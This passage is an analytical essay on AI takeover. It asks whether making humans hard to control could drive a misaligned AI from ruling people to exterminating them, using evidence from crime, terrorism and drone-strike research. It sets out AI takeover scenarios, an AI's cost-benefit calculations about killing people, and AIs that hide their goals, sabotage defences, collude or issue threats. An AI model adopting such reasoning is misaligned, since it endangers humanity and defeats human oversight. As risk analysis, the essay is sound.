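Being visible to the government was not safe either. Even with full internet access, about three-quarters of the killings were untargeted, and the people most at risk of targeted killing were those the government considered most important to the opposition. Better surveillance may have lowered the average resident's risk of death but raised an organiser's.

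### How far an AI would resemble these governments

Several differences suggest that an AI would be more willing to kill than the governments in these studies. Most governments needed at least some of the population as taxpayers, workers or soldiers. They also worried about foreign intervention. In the model of Esteban and colleagues, the threat of intervention limits how many people a government can kill, and this limit can prevent a mass killing altogether. An AI that had defeated every government would face no such limit unless other AIs imposed one. An AI with enough robots also wouldn't need people to carry out a massacre, while a government needs thousands, any of whom might refuse or talk.

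Other differences point the opposite way. Governments killed indiscriminately largely because they lacked informers, interpreters and people to read intercepted messages. An AI would have plenty of capacity for this work, as the section on control explained, so a population would need to do much more to become as hard to monitor as a Vietnamese village was for American soldiers. Human killers also had motives that an AI might lack. In the group-level data of Esteban and colleagues, minorities whose religion differed from that of the dominant group were more likely to suffer massacres, even after allowing for oil, wealth and population. The difficulty of controlling a group can't easily explain this, so the human record probably overstates how often that difficulty alone leads to killing.

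The studies also concern people who were already fighting, or who lived among those who were. Storing food, holding cash and using encryption are much milder forms of resistance. Billions of people now use encrypted messaging, including in countries whose governments dislike it, without causing a wave of mass killing. But those governments seldom believed that an encrypted group chat might destroy them within a year. An AI worried about a rival could treat a hidden computer as a government treats a hidden army, and guerrilla war would then be the better comparison.

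The largest gap between these cases and extermination by an AI is the purpose of the killing. No government in these studies could have killed everyone, and most killed part of a population to rule the rest or take its land. Even the highest estimate of deaths in Darfur is about 6 percent of the region's people. An AI with too few robots to police every district and no reliable way to kill everyone might likewise destroy the districts it couldn't monitor. The human evidence supports that danger much better than it supports a switch to total extermination, which would require both a capability no government has had and a reason to prefer killing everyone to ruling the survivors through fear.

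## How often a blocked option is replaced by a worse one

Studies of mass killing mostly cover attackers who went ahead, so they can't show how many gave up once control became difficult. Criminologists have better data because they often study what offenders do after someone installs a lock, camera or street light. Other researchers have asked similar questions about terrorists and repressive governments.

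### Crime

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes an analysis by Guerette and Bowers (2009) of more than 200 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. In 102 of these, researchers could check whether crime had moved, for instance to another street, time of day or type of offence. The 102 evaluations yielded 574 observations. Crime appeared to move in 26 percent of them. In 27 percent, crime appeared to fall beyond what the measure had targeted, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of amounts, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

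The standard of evidence was loose. Two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center recommends using the figures only as a general guide. The figures are shares of observations, so the 26 percent doesn't mean that a quarter of offenders switched to something else. It also can't be used to estimate how many AIs a measure would displace.

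Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that police operations concentrated on small areas were more likely to reduce crime in nearby areas than to push it there. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

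But these two reviews mainly measure whether crime moves nearby, and a burglar who moves to the next street does no more harm than before. Reverse displacement is closer to what criminologists call *malign displacement*, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing defines as a shift to more serious offences, or to similar offences with more serious consequences. Even a rare shift of this kind could outweigh the benefit if the new offence were bad enough. Suppose better locks prevent 100 burglaries, and 95 of the burglars give up while five commit a robbery instead. The locks do more harm than good only if a robbery is more than 20 times as bad as a burglary. In the worked example of the AI's choice, extermination was only twice as bad as subjugation, so the measures could displace up to 56 percent of AIs before they did more harm than good. If misaligned AIs behaved like burglars, reverse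 displacement would be a minor worry.

### Terrorism and repression

Terrorists seem to substitute more readily. Hijackings fell sharply in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to model how each kind of attack moved with the others, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. It found that as hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes this as terrorists replacing hijackings one for one with other attacks that were complicated to organise.

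Some attacks, including incidents involving diplomats, fell along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler therefore distinguish substitutes, which replace each other, from complements, which rise and fall together. Subjugation and extermination might be complements for an AI that still needs to persuade people to help it.

It is harder to say whether the new attacks were worse, because a hijacker might hold a hundred passengers and release them all, while an assassin might threaten only one person but kill him. Sandler has drawn a clearer conclusion about a different shift. He told the US National Science Foundation that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but the human toll was greater. According to a systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada, metal detectors reduce hijackings, but displacement to other attacks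 is only a possibility. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

Repressive governments also change their methods under outside pressure. When United Nations human rights bodies publicly criticised a government for one kind of physical abuse, such as torture or political killing, that abuse tended to decrease and others to increase. Criticism gives a government reason to avoid some methods, but the government still has the same opponents. The evidence is only a correlation, and it is difficult to match a particular criticism to a particular change because the UN usually criticised several abuses at once. It singled out just one in only 17 percent of the country-years in which it criticised any.

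Payne and Abouharb (2015), in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift to forced disappearance*, studied a treaty that exposes its members to UN monitoring. Abouharb reports in The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise* that member governments were more likely than others to switch from killing opponents openly to making them disappear. Without a body or witnesses, it is hard to hold the government responsible. Governments choose whether to join, so members may have differed from the rest in other ways. The new method also isn't obviously deadlier than the old one. These studies are much stronger evidence that attackers replace one method with another than that they choose a worse one.

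### Detention and drone strikes

A dispute about American counter-terrorism is closer to reverse displacement, because the restricted option was capturing suspects and the alternative was killing them. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States held terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay and in secret CIA prisons. The Supreme Court ruled against parts of this system in 2004, 2006 and 2008, and President Obama ordered an end to it in January 2009. Drone strikes rose greatly over the same period.

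Baxter (2014), in *Truth Within the Rubble*, a master's thesis by a US Army officer, collects the figures.

| | Bush administration | Obama administration, to early 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | 779 people held at Guantánamo, 136 sent to other countries | 10 foreign suspects |
| Drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia | About 50 | About 417 |
| People killed by the strikes | About 470 | 2,400 to 3,000 |

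The journalist Daniel Klaidman argued in his book *Kill or Capture* that the first change helped cause the second. If the government could no longer hold suspects, it had a reason to kill them or let them go. His main example is Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhani, a Somali al-Qaeda leader. By Klaidman's account, Obama ordered a team to kill Nabhani in 2009, although generals warned that the laws of war would protect him once he was defenceless.

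Others put the turning point earlier. In May 2004, the CIA's inspector general wrote a highly critical report on the agency's prisons and interrogations. Zenko, in *Why Did the CIA Stop Torturing and Start Killing?*, credits the reporter Mark Mazzetti with showing how much the agency relied on that report to justify moving from capturing people to killing them. The first drone strike in Pakistan came a month after the report. But Mazzetti said in an interview carried by the radio station WFDD that the link was not direct cause and effect.

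The Obama administration rejected the whole idea. John Brennan, the president's counter-terrorism adviser, called it absurd and said that officials had an "unqualified preference" for capture because prisoners provided intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Targeting and Causation* (2012) quotes Brennan and adds that the critics had no evidence about the reasoning of anyone who made the decisions. It also points out that detention hadn't ended. The administration was indicting terrorism suspects at about twice the rate of its predecessor, and in one recent case American forces had captured a Somali man named Warsame, held him on a ship for two months and then sent him to New York for trial. (Opinio Juris counts dozens of people held through the criminal courts, while Baxter's figure of 10 covers only foreign terrorists captured.)

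Capture was also impractical in many places. The Hoover Institution endorses Obama's observation that an attempt to capture someone would often endanger more civilians and American personnel than a drone strike. In those cases, the alternative to a strike was to do nothing, so the strike didn't replace a capture.

Baxter gives more weight to the supply of drones. Before 2008, armed American drones could reach targets in Yemen and Somalia from only three bases, and their range was about 500 nautical miles. A new model, first used in a lethal strike in October 2007, could fly more than three times as far and carry over seven times the weight of weapons. By 2011, there were seven bases and almost 300 armed drones. Baxter also points out that the increase in strikes began under Bush, before Obama ordered any closures. Bush authorised 18 strikes outside Iraq and Afghanistan from 2001 to 2007,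 and 37 in 2008.

The timing is weaker evidence against Klaidman than this suggests. Two of the Supreme Court's rulings came before 2008, and the last prisoner arrived at Guantánamo in March of that year. Detention was therefore already becoming less attractive when the strikes increased, and a later chapter of Baxter's thesis attributes the change to both the government's defeats in court and the new drones. Because the defeats and the drones came at about the same time, the yearly totals can't separate their effects. That would take records of individual decisions, showing how often officials could have captured someone safely but chose a strike because they had nowhere to hold him. Nabhani may be one such case, though officials chose to capture Warsame.

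Limits on detention probably contributed to some killings, but drones probably explain most of the increase. If the 2004 report gave the CIA a reason to prefer killing, the agency acted on that reason only occasionally until it had enough aircraft.

Brennan's point about intelligence suggests that the limits could also have weakened the CIA's reason to take prisoners, even where it could still hold them lawfully. Much of a living prisoner's value to the agency (the equivalent of *h* in the model of the AI's choice) was what he might reveal, and restrictions on harsh interrogation may have reduced that value, at least in the agency's opinion. The restrictions also protected prisoners from torture, and that protection could be worth a great deal even if the restrictions caused some killings.

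Making killing less attractive wouldn't necessarily bring back the milder option. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, who had argued that limits on detention led to more drone strikes, later expected that strikes might decline without more captures followed by trials. He worried that the United States would then have no adequate way to deal with the threat. People it might have killed or captured would remain free, which is the outcome resistance to an AI would aim for.

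### Giving police a milder weapon

Adding a milder option might reduce killing if removing one can increase it. Many American police departments have bought Tasers, which disable people with an electric shock, on the theory that officers would then shoot fewer people. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) tested this theory in Chicago. Only sergeants and training officers carried Tasers until March 2010, when the department issued about 400 to patrol officers.

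Ba and Grogger used police reports of 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, of which 733 involved firearms. They compared the change in use of force among patrol officers with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. The comparison assumes that the two changes would have been equal without the new Tasers.

In the first two and a half years, patrol officers used Tasers far more often, but their use of other kinds of force declined little. Their total use of force rose by an estimated 10 percent, although the increase was only marginally significant. Softer penalties for moderate crimes carry the same risk, as discussed earlier.

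Late in 2012, the department retrained its officers with material that covered health risks and legal liability more fully. Ba and Grogger estimate that after the retraining, Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by about 14 percent. Officers used Tasers in place of both gentler methods and what Ba and Grogger call major force, such as punches, kicks and baton blows. Neither the number of injured civilians nor police use of firearms changed significantly.

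| Incidents per 100 officers a month | Patrol officers, before March 2010 | Patrol officers, after retraining | Sergeants, before March 2010 | Sergeants, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All force | 2.59 | 2.63 | 1.62 | 2.03 |
| Tasers | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Major force | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Firearms | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In the raw rates, patrol officers used force about as often after the retraining as before they had Tasers. The estimated 14 percent reduction comes from assuming that they would otherwise have used force more often, as sergeants did. Most of the apparent reduction in major force comes from the same assumption. If something peculiar to sergeants caused their increase, Tasers may not have replaced much force.

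The result on firearms is also less certain than it sounds. The best estimate is that incidents fell by 0.016 per 100 officers a month after the retraining, with a standard error of 0.014. The original rate was about 0.05, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of more than four-fifths to a rise of about a fifth. The Chicago results therefore provide no evidence that Tasers reduced police gunfire, but they don't show that Tasers made no difference. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, again found that Taser use increased greatly and firearm use did not fall.

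Ba and Grogger describe an earlier training-ground experiment that had more encouraging results. When officers faced potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the 32 without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers. But these officers knew that nobody would kill them. On the street, officers may not trust a Taser to stop someone who is armed.

Armies can also offer a milder option by promising to spare people who surrender, although this mainly affects what the weaker side does. Suppose surrounded soldiers think they have a 20 percent chance of surviving if they fight on. If survival is all they care about, they should surrender whenever they believe the enemy spares more than 20 percent of its prisoners. Each surrender also saves the enemy the losses of a last stand. Indiscriminate massacres, like those in the last section, tend to discourage surrender.

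The promise has to be believable, and the winner needs some way to take prisoners, since a drone can't accept a surrender. Even then, the case for saving lives this way rests on reasoning about incentives, which can fail. Police officers in Chicago didn't fire their guns less when they had Tasers, though it had seemed obvious that they would.

### Which attackers substitute most

Displacement would be complete only if offenders were set on committing a certain number of crimes and didn't care much which ones. The crime reviews suggest that few offenders are like this, and that many commit fewer crimes when the easy opportunities disappear. A terrorist group is different because it has a campaign to continue, and kidnapping may serve that campaign about as well as hijacking. Similarly, a government that wants to be rid of its opponents still wants this after signing a treaty. Attackers with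 a lasting goal and several adequate ways to pursue it are probably the most likely to substitute.

The evidence for this is moderate at best, since none of these studies used the same method to compare different kinds of attacker. The crime evaluations looked for effects of individual projects, often in neighbouring streets, while Enders and Sandler tracked terrorism around the world for two decades. If criminologists missed crimes that moved far away, or if some of the increase in kidnapping was not caused by metal detectors, burglars and terrorists may differ less than they appear to.

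Even with a lasting goal, an actor replaces a blocked option only if it has a suitable alternative. Officers making an arrest have a clear goal, but the Taser didn't measurably replace the gun, perhaps because it can't substitute for one in the most dangerous encounters. The United States wanted to stop al-Qaeda throughout the 2000s but began using drone strikes in large numbers only once it had the drones and the bases. For an AI, the equivalent condition is a high p_K, the chance that killing people would leave it secure.

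The AI in the argument resembles the terrorist group more than the burglar, because it has a lasting goal and can plan around obstacles. If AIs switched from subjugation to extermination one for one, as hijackers reportedly switched to other complicated attacks, anti-control measures would deter none of them, whereas the worked example required 44 percent to be deterred. But the AI wants power in order to achieve its lasting goal, and takeover is only one way to pursue that goal. If trading with people would serve the goal better than killing them, an AI that readily switches methods would trade.

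## Whether leaving subjugation possible would protect humanity

If an AI would switch from ruling people to killing them once ruling became difficult, people might be safer if they stayed easy to rule. Subjugation would then be a *safety valve*, a less harmful option left open so that an attacker does not take a worse one. A shopkeeper reasons the same way when he tells his staff to hand over the money in a robbery, because he would rather lose it than give the robber a reason to shoot. Nobody appears to have defended this policy for AI takeover in print, so the case for it here is a reconstruction.

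If people can't prevent a takeover, their preparations affect only what the AI does with them after it wins. If it can easily watch and confine them, it has little reason to kill them for its own security. Survivors may also get another chance to free themselves if the AI breaks down, loses a war against another AI or changes its goals.

### What has to be true

Leaving subjugation possible would help protect humanity only if the AI prefers ruling people to exterminating them by a modest margin, such as the 6.8 points in the worked example. Otherwise resistance wouldn't change the AI's choice, and people would gain nothing by staying weak.

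The AI also has to know that people are easy to rule. If it wrongly suspects them of running hidden workshops, it may kill people who would have given it no trouble. Keeping subjugation possible requires almost everyone to cooperate. If forty engineers are enough to build a rival AI, one determined group could make subjugation unworkable even if the other eight billion people had left it possible.

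Finally, the AI has to keep preferring to rule people rather than exterminate them. In the example, it would choose extermination if its chance of succeeding rose from 80 percent to about 87 percent, which a better pathogen might achieve. Its ability to rule would probably improve too, but people would be safe only as long as it kept pace with the AI's ability to exterminate them.

### More attempts at takeover

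Leaving subjugation possible makes takeover more attractive, because people who are easy to rule improve what Carlsmith calls the AI's best rogue option. This wouldn't change the decision of an AI that could take over very easily by many routes. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that much of the classic case for AI risk assumes such an AI, and that the decision becomes substantially more complex without that assumption. A less dominant AI might attempt a takeover only because people would be easy to rule afterwards.

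Even if the valve is meant for takeovers that nobody can prevent, as a defender could reply, people would have to adopt it years in advance, without knowing whether they faced one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent. He thought it plausible that misaligned systems would steal money or seize infrastructure in increasingly serious incidents, and that people would contain them and tighten the rules each time. Those estimates are several years old, but even someone with a much higher figure would expect some futures in which resistance could stop a takeover. In those futures, a population that had kept itself governable would be less able to stop one.

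### Killing people later

An AI that spares people today can kill them later, when it no longer needs their work or when killing them has become easy. Bales points out that people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions that affect it, and that disenfranchisement removes this safeguard. Leaving subjugation possible would also leave people with fewer defences if the AI later decided to kill them.

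The valve could do a lot for people alive now by delaying extermination, even if it did almost nothing for humanity's long-term survival. Suppose the AI has a 2 percent chance each year of deciding to kill everyone. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years can expect to live about 27 of them, but humanity has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting two centuries.

The yearly risk of extermination might also fall, because as an AI grows stronger, it has less to fear from people and so less reason to kill them for security. But its wish to use their land and energy for something else could grow over the same period, and people don't reduce that wish by staying easy to rule.

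### Giving in to threats

A population known to give in to threats may also attract more of them. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned AI could threaten mass destruction to get what it wants, even if it doesn't hate people. Suppose the AI gains 10 points if people yield to a threat and loses 30 if they refuse, because it must then either launch a risky attack or back down. The threat is worth making only if the AI thinks people are more than 75 percent likely to yield. If it is convinced that they would always yield, it loses its main reason not to threaten them.

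People could try to refuse threats from an AI that hasn't won and submit only to one that has. An AI would then have a strong reason to appear to have already won, for instance by cutting communications and impersonating officials. This policy would be useful only if people could check for themselves whether the AI had won.

### Comparing subjugation with extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith follows him loosely, using the term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Human extinction would ordinarily qualify, and permanent rule by a misaligned AI probably would too, since people would no longer choose which future to pursue. If so, leaving subjugation possible would replace one existential catastrophe with another.

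Ord's definition deliberately leaves unsettled what it takes for a future to count as open to humanity. Carlsmith notes that AI rulers could choose a very good future, just as anyone could jump out of a window but probably won't. If that is enough for the future to count as open, subjugation might leave humanity's potential intact. If the future must also be reasonably likely, subjugation probably destroys most of that potential.

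Ord also counts any new kinds of moral agent that people create as part of humanity. By that definition, an AI civilisation might fulfil humanity's potential by itself. Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems will come to share good goals just because those goals are right, since an AI built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He mentions but doesn't explore other possible grounds for optimism, such as the AIs being conscious and happy, or sharing some human values. Such a civilisation could exist whether or not people survived, so this optimism makes both extinction and subjugation seem less bad but gives little reason to prefer subjugation.

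Subjugation could range from a loss of political influence to a life of confinement. Bales mostly sets aside how bad disempowerment would be, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a society losing democratic control. He also describes a view on which people are dominated by anyone able to control them illegitimately, even if they never do. On this view, even gentle AI rule would be a serious harm.

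Some forms of subjugation could be worse than death. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions that an AI might mistreat people to threaten someone who cared about them, perhaps because another system had paid it to. He thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm people this way. But a policy of staying alive no matter what would keep people alive even in those cases.

### When the valve would help

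Whether the valve helps depends on how bad subjugation is compared with extermination, how likely people are to recover power, and how many AIs would attempt a takeover whatever people did. The worked example can include all three. As before, extermination counts as a harm of 1 and lasting subjugation as a harm of s. Let r be the chance that subjugated people regain power, which counts as no harm, and x the chance that the AI kills them later. The expected harm of being subjugated is then

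x + (1 − r − x)s

Suppose a share q of the AIs that would attack an unprepared population would also attack a prepared one. With the earlier chances of success, 90 percent for subjugation and 80 percent for extermination, leaving subjugation possible protects people if 0.9 times the harm of subjugation, measured as a fraction of the harm of extermination, is less than 0.8q.

| Harm of lasting subjugation (s) | Chance of recovery (r) | Chance of later killing (x) | Share that must attack regardless (q) |
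|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | No share is enough |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 20% | No share is enough |

If outside options are spread evenly, as in the earlier calculation, 92 percent of AIs would attack regardless, so keeping subjugation possible would help in every row that gives a percentage. But when the AI had only a 60 percent chance of successful extermination, the same measures caused no AI to switch, so keeping subjugation possible would not have protected anyone.

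For anyone who thinks permanent subjugation is as bad as extinction, the valve helps only if subjugated people have more than an 11 percent chance of regaining power, even if every AI would attack regardless. But an AI that foresaw more than about a 7 percent chance of losing power to them soon after taking over would prefer to exterminate them. The chance of recovery therefore cannot be both high enough for the valve to help and low enough for the AI to choose subjugation.

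The conflict doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. For someone who cares only about who holds power in the long run, the worst outcome is the one that gives the AI the best chance of keeping power. If an AI rules people because that is more secure for it than exterminating them, then being ruled is the outcome this person should least want.

The two sides' interests conflict less if the AI has another reason to keep people alive. If people's work were worth 25 points to it instead of 2, it would accept up to about a 24 percent chance of losing power. The AI might also care less about losing power in the distant future. If it valued each year at 99 percent of the year before, it would accept about a 20 percent chance of losing power after a century. People could also recover in some way the AI didn't foresee, or the AI could choose to give power back. A large chance of recovery has to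 come from possibilities like these.

### Surrender after defeat

Humanity could be able to surrender without being easy to rule, just as an army can fight hard and still lay down its weapons once it has lost. Weakness before a conflict makes the AI more likely to win, whereas the ability to surrender mainly affects what the AI does after winning.

In the worked example, suppose a credible surrender by the prepared population would halve the AI's loss from monitoring to 5 points and raise its chance of ruling successfully from 75 to 85 percent, because much of the difficulty came from people who kept resisting after defeat. Subjugation would then be worth 81.7 to the AI, slightly more than the 80 it expects from extermination. This is still less than the 86.8 it expects from an unprepared population, so resistance would keep about three-quarters of its deterrent effect without making the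 AI switch to extermination. If surrender raised the chance of success only to 82.5 percent, the AI would still choose extermination.

Surrender requires a leader who can order it and be obeyed. A resistance of independent groups in millions of basements is hard to defeat because it has no leaders to capture, but that also means nobody can call it off. The AI must also be able to check that people have submitted, and it must know before it attacks that it could accept a surrender. Otherwise it might exterminate them without making any demands.

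People who surrendered to an AI would have no way to enforce the terms. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, explains why humans and AIs can't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other. If an AI broke it, there might be no people left to sue, and there would be no court to hear the case. A promise to spare people who surrender has the same weakness. People could prove that they meant to keep their side of the deal by handing over their weapons, but they would still depend on the AI wanting to keep them alive.

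Salib and Goldstein also expect each side to try to disempower the other permanently, because a defeated opponent could regroup and launch a devastating counterattack. An AI would therefore want a surrender that people could never reverse. Giving up more of their means to rebel would make people's submission more credible but their recovery less likely. Such a surrender could save the lives of people alive at the time, but it would do little for someone who cared mainly about humanity keeping control in the long run.

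Some defences would be easier to give up than others. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might do great harm to an AI but only modest harm to people. A small group of operators could hand over such a system after a defeat, whereas nobody could hand over every private computer in the world. But the AI would also need to sabotage fewer places before attacking if the defence were centralised.

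Verifiable surrender looks feasible if building a rival AI requires chip factories and large data centres, since people could give those up in plain view. It looks close to impossible if people could build a rival AI in a basement, which is unfortunately the case in which their resistance would most worry the AI.

People might also avoid complete surrender by sharing power with the AI. Carlsmith considers an AI with so many backup copies that people couldn't destroy them all without shutting down the internet, or with weapons that would make continued fighting extremely destructive. Both sides might then accept a compromise, such as confining the AI to a limited domain. He doubts the compromise would last, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power, and its continued presence would give it opportunities to do so.

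### A better outside option

Giving the AI a better life without a takeover could also protect humanity. This would increase what the AI gains by not attacking, rather than what it gains by attacking, as making people easy to rule does. In the worked example, a prepared population could deter the AI by offering it deals worth more than 80, while an unprepared one would have to offer more than 86.8. Resistance and good terms therefore work better together than either does alone.

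Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, similar to the rights corporations have. They first model the present situation, in which an AI has no rights and its owner can delete it. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack, even though both would do better at peace. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

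Contracts let the two sides make small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. Suppose each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, if later gains count as much as earlier ones. With one exchange a day, trade would be worth more than 5,000 to the AI only if it valued gains a year away at roughly 80 percent or more of gains today.

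The model covers both forms of takeover, since an "attack" is anything that permanently disempowers or destroys the other side. But it seems too favourable to trade, because in the model trade keeps producing value while the winner of a war gets a fixed amount. An AI that had seized the world's factories could keep producing too. Trade would then be better for it only if it gained more each year from trading with people than from running everything alone, after allowing for what it might lose in the war.

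Contract rights wouldn't guarantee peace. Humans and AIs would both do best by cooperating, but each would do better to attack if it expected the other to attack. If lasting trade has a payoff of 6,000 for the AI, it should cooperate only if it thinks people are at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff is 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for people to exploit, because giving up that advantage would make people's intentions easier to believe.

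The proposal stops working once an AI can defeat people while losing almost nothing, or has nothing to gain from their work. It could also fail if energy became so scarce that feeding people used more of it than their work was worth. An AI with property could use its wealth to become powerful enough to defeat people easily, so an early peace might end in a war that people have no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons and political influence, and punishing violations much more severely than the immediate harm would justify. The rights would make such penalties possible, because an AI that owns property has something to lose. The rules would still fail if people couldn't detect violations or had become too weak to punish them.

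Carlsmith considers rewards more generally, including ones that an AI company could offer by itself. People might not know what a misaligned AI wants, especially if it is hiding its goals, but they could save a copy of it and decide on a suitable reward later, once they had better ways to read its motives. They might also reward an AI that had been quietly working against them. A company could avoid this by rewarding something it can check, such as a report of another AI's misconduct, backed by evidence. Legal protections for all AIs could help without any such check, because an AI that took over would probably lose them by destroying the legal system that provided them.

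An offer also has no effect if the AI doesn't believe it. Researchers have sometimes made false offers to AIs in experiments, which gives later systems a reason to doubt new ones. Carlsmith suggests setting aside a channel for communicating with AIs that nobody ever uses to lie to them. Humanity might also have to compete with the offers of other AIs that are planning a takeover and want the same AI's help. Humanity could most easily reward AIs that get most of what they want from a small amount of resources, and probably couldn't offer enough to one that always wants more.

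Carlsmith is most optimistic about rewarding weaker AIs, because a sufficiently dominant AI could get more of any reward by taking control itself. Leaving subjugation possible would restrain such an AI no more than rewards would, because it could easily rule people however much they had prepared to resist.

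## What the argument implies for measures against surveillance and coercion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made one of the fullest cases for preparing society to withstand a hostile AI. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up, because the profit motive alone won't lead to the right ones. He called his programme *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It favours technology that protects people over technology that harms them, provided the protection doesn't give more power to a central authority. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), groups the work into defences against disease, physical attack, hacking and manipulation.

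Some of these defences make people harder to kill and others make them harder to control, so the programme is a good test of the argument.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario about superhuman AI. In its worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the economy, and the people in charge trust it. By mid-2030, people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The AI spreads a dozen slow-acting biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Resistance plays no part in its decision, so this is not a case of reverse displacement.

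*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) argues that such a clean victory is unlikely, because the defenders would have advanced technology too. Buterin's main example is disease, where he guesses that better indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, or 18 in total. He thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough and a 10-fold reduction would not.

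Suppose each person with an engineered disease would normally infect 15 others, and the defences cut this by a factor of 18, to about 0.83. Each person the AI infected directly would then lead to about six cases in total before the outbreak died out. To reach eight billion people, the AI would have to infect more than 1.3 billion itself. Premise 4 relied on a pathogen that spreads without help. If the AI has to reach people one by one, killing them requires much of the same searching as controlling them, so hiding protects people against both.

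Buterin argues that these defences could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, if the attack had a high chance of at least partly failing. He doesn't expect them to defeat the AI. A deterred AI would keep its position, so people might survive without getting their power back.

He also says that the defences work only if local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack the defences, and it hasn't persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. All three conditions are protections against control. Air sensors don't protect a city if the AI can switch them off or has persuaded the council not to buy them. People therefore can't become hard to kill without also becoming at least somewhat harder to control, which is a strong argument for Buterin's mixed programme.

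Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that such measures could prevent a sudden, total victory but doubts that they would win a war. Even if France's power grid resisted hacking, France would have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's largest economies. He also expects that misaligned AIs would be designing the defences and would sabotage them. The AIs could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover.

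Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, suggests in reply that human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 best projects and look for good ideas the AI had left out. This check would be especially useful against reverse displacement, because an AI that planned to kill people could give them excellent encryption without endangering its plan, as long as their air filters were poor.

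Buterin's support for spreading AI widely is harder to reconcile with the argument, because an AI that fears a rival has more reason to fear everyone if capable models are on millions of private computers. He thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he rejects the idea that well-meaning companies should race to build dangerous AI first so that they have time to make it safe. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his alternative as public access to models, combined with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

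Those models could also help people defend themselves, making both forms of takeover less likely to succeed. The outcome depends largely on whose side the other AIs take. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thinks that if no aligned superintelligence existed, several misaligned ones would probably combine against humanity and share what they gained. Davidson replies that one of them might do better by reporting the others to humans for a reward. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, favours broad access because it gives defenders better tools, but says he would reconsider if a model by itself could pose a material extinction risk.

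### Encryption, surveillance and manipulation

The argument applies most strongly to encryption, which hinders monitoring but doesn't stop a pathogen, and to much of what Buterin calls "sanctuary technologies". Blockchain Commons describes a manifesto he posted in March 2026 and a 38-page mandate from the Ethereum Foundation, both of which aim to let people cooperate without coercion or domination. People with these tools but no protection against mass killing would be in the dangerous row of the worked example.

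But encryption might not change the AI's choice much. An AI that controlled people's phones could read messages before they were encrypted. It might also break the encryption. *AI #197*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that US agencies and eight technology companies have responded to recent advances in cryptography by urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. An AI that broke the encryption could still see what people were doing, so the encryption would neither deter it nor give it a reason to kill.

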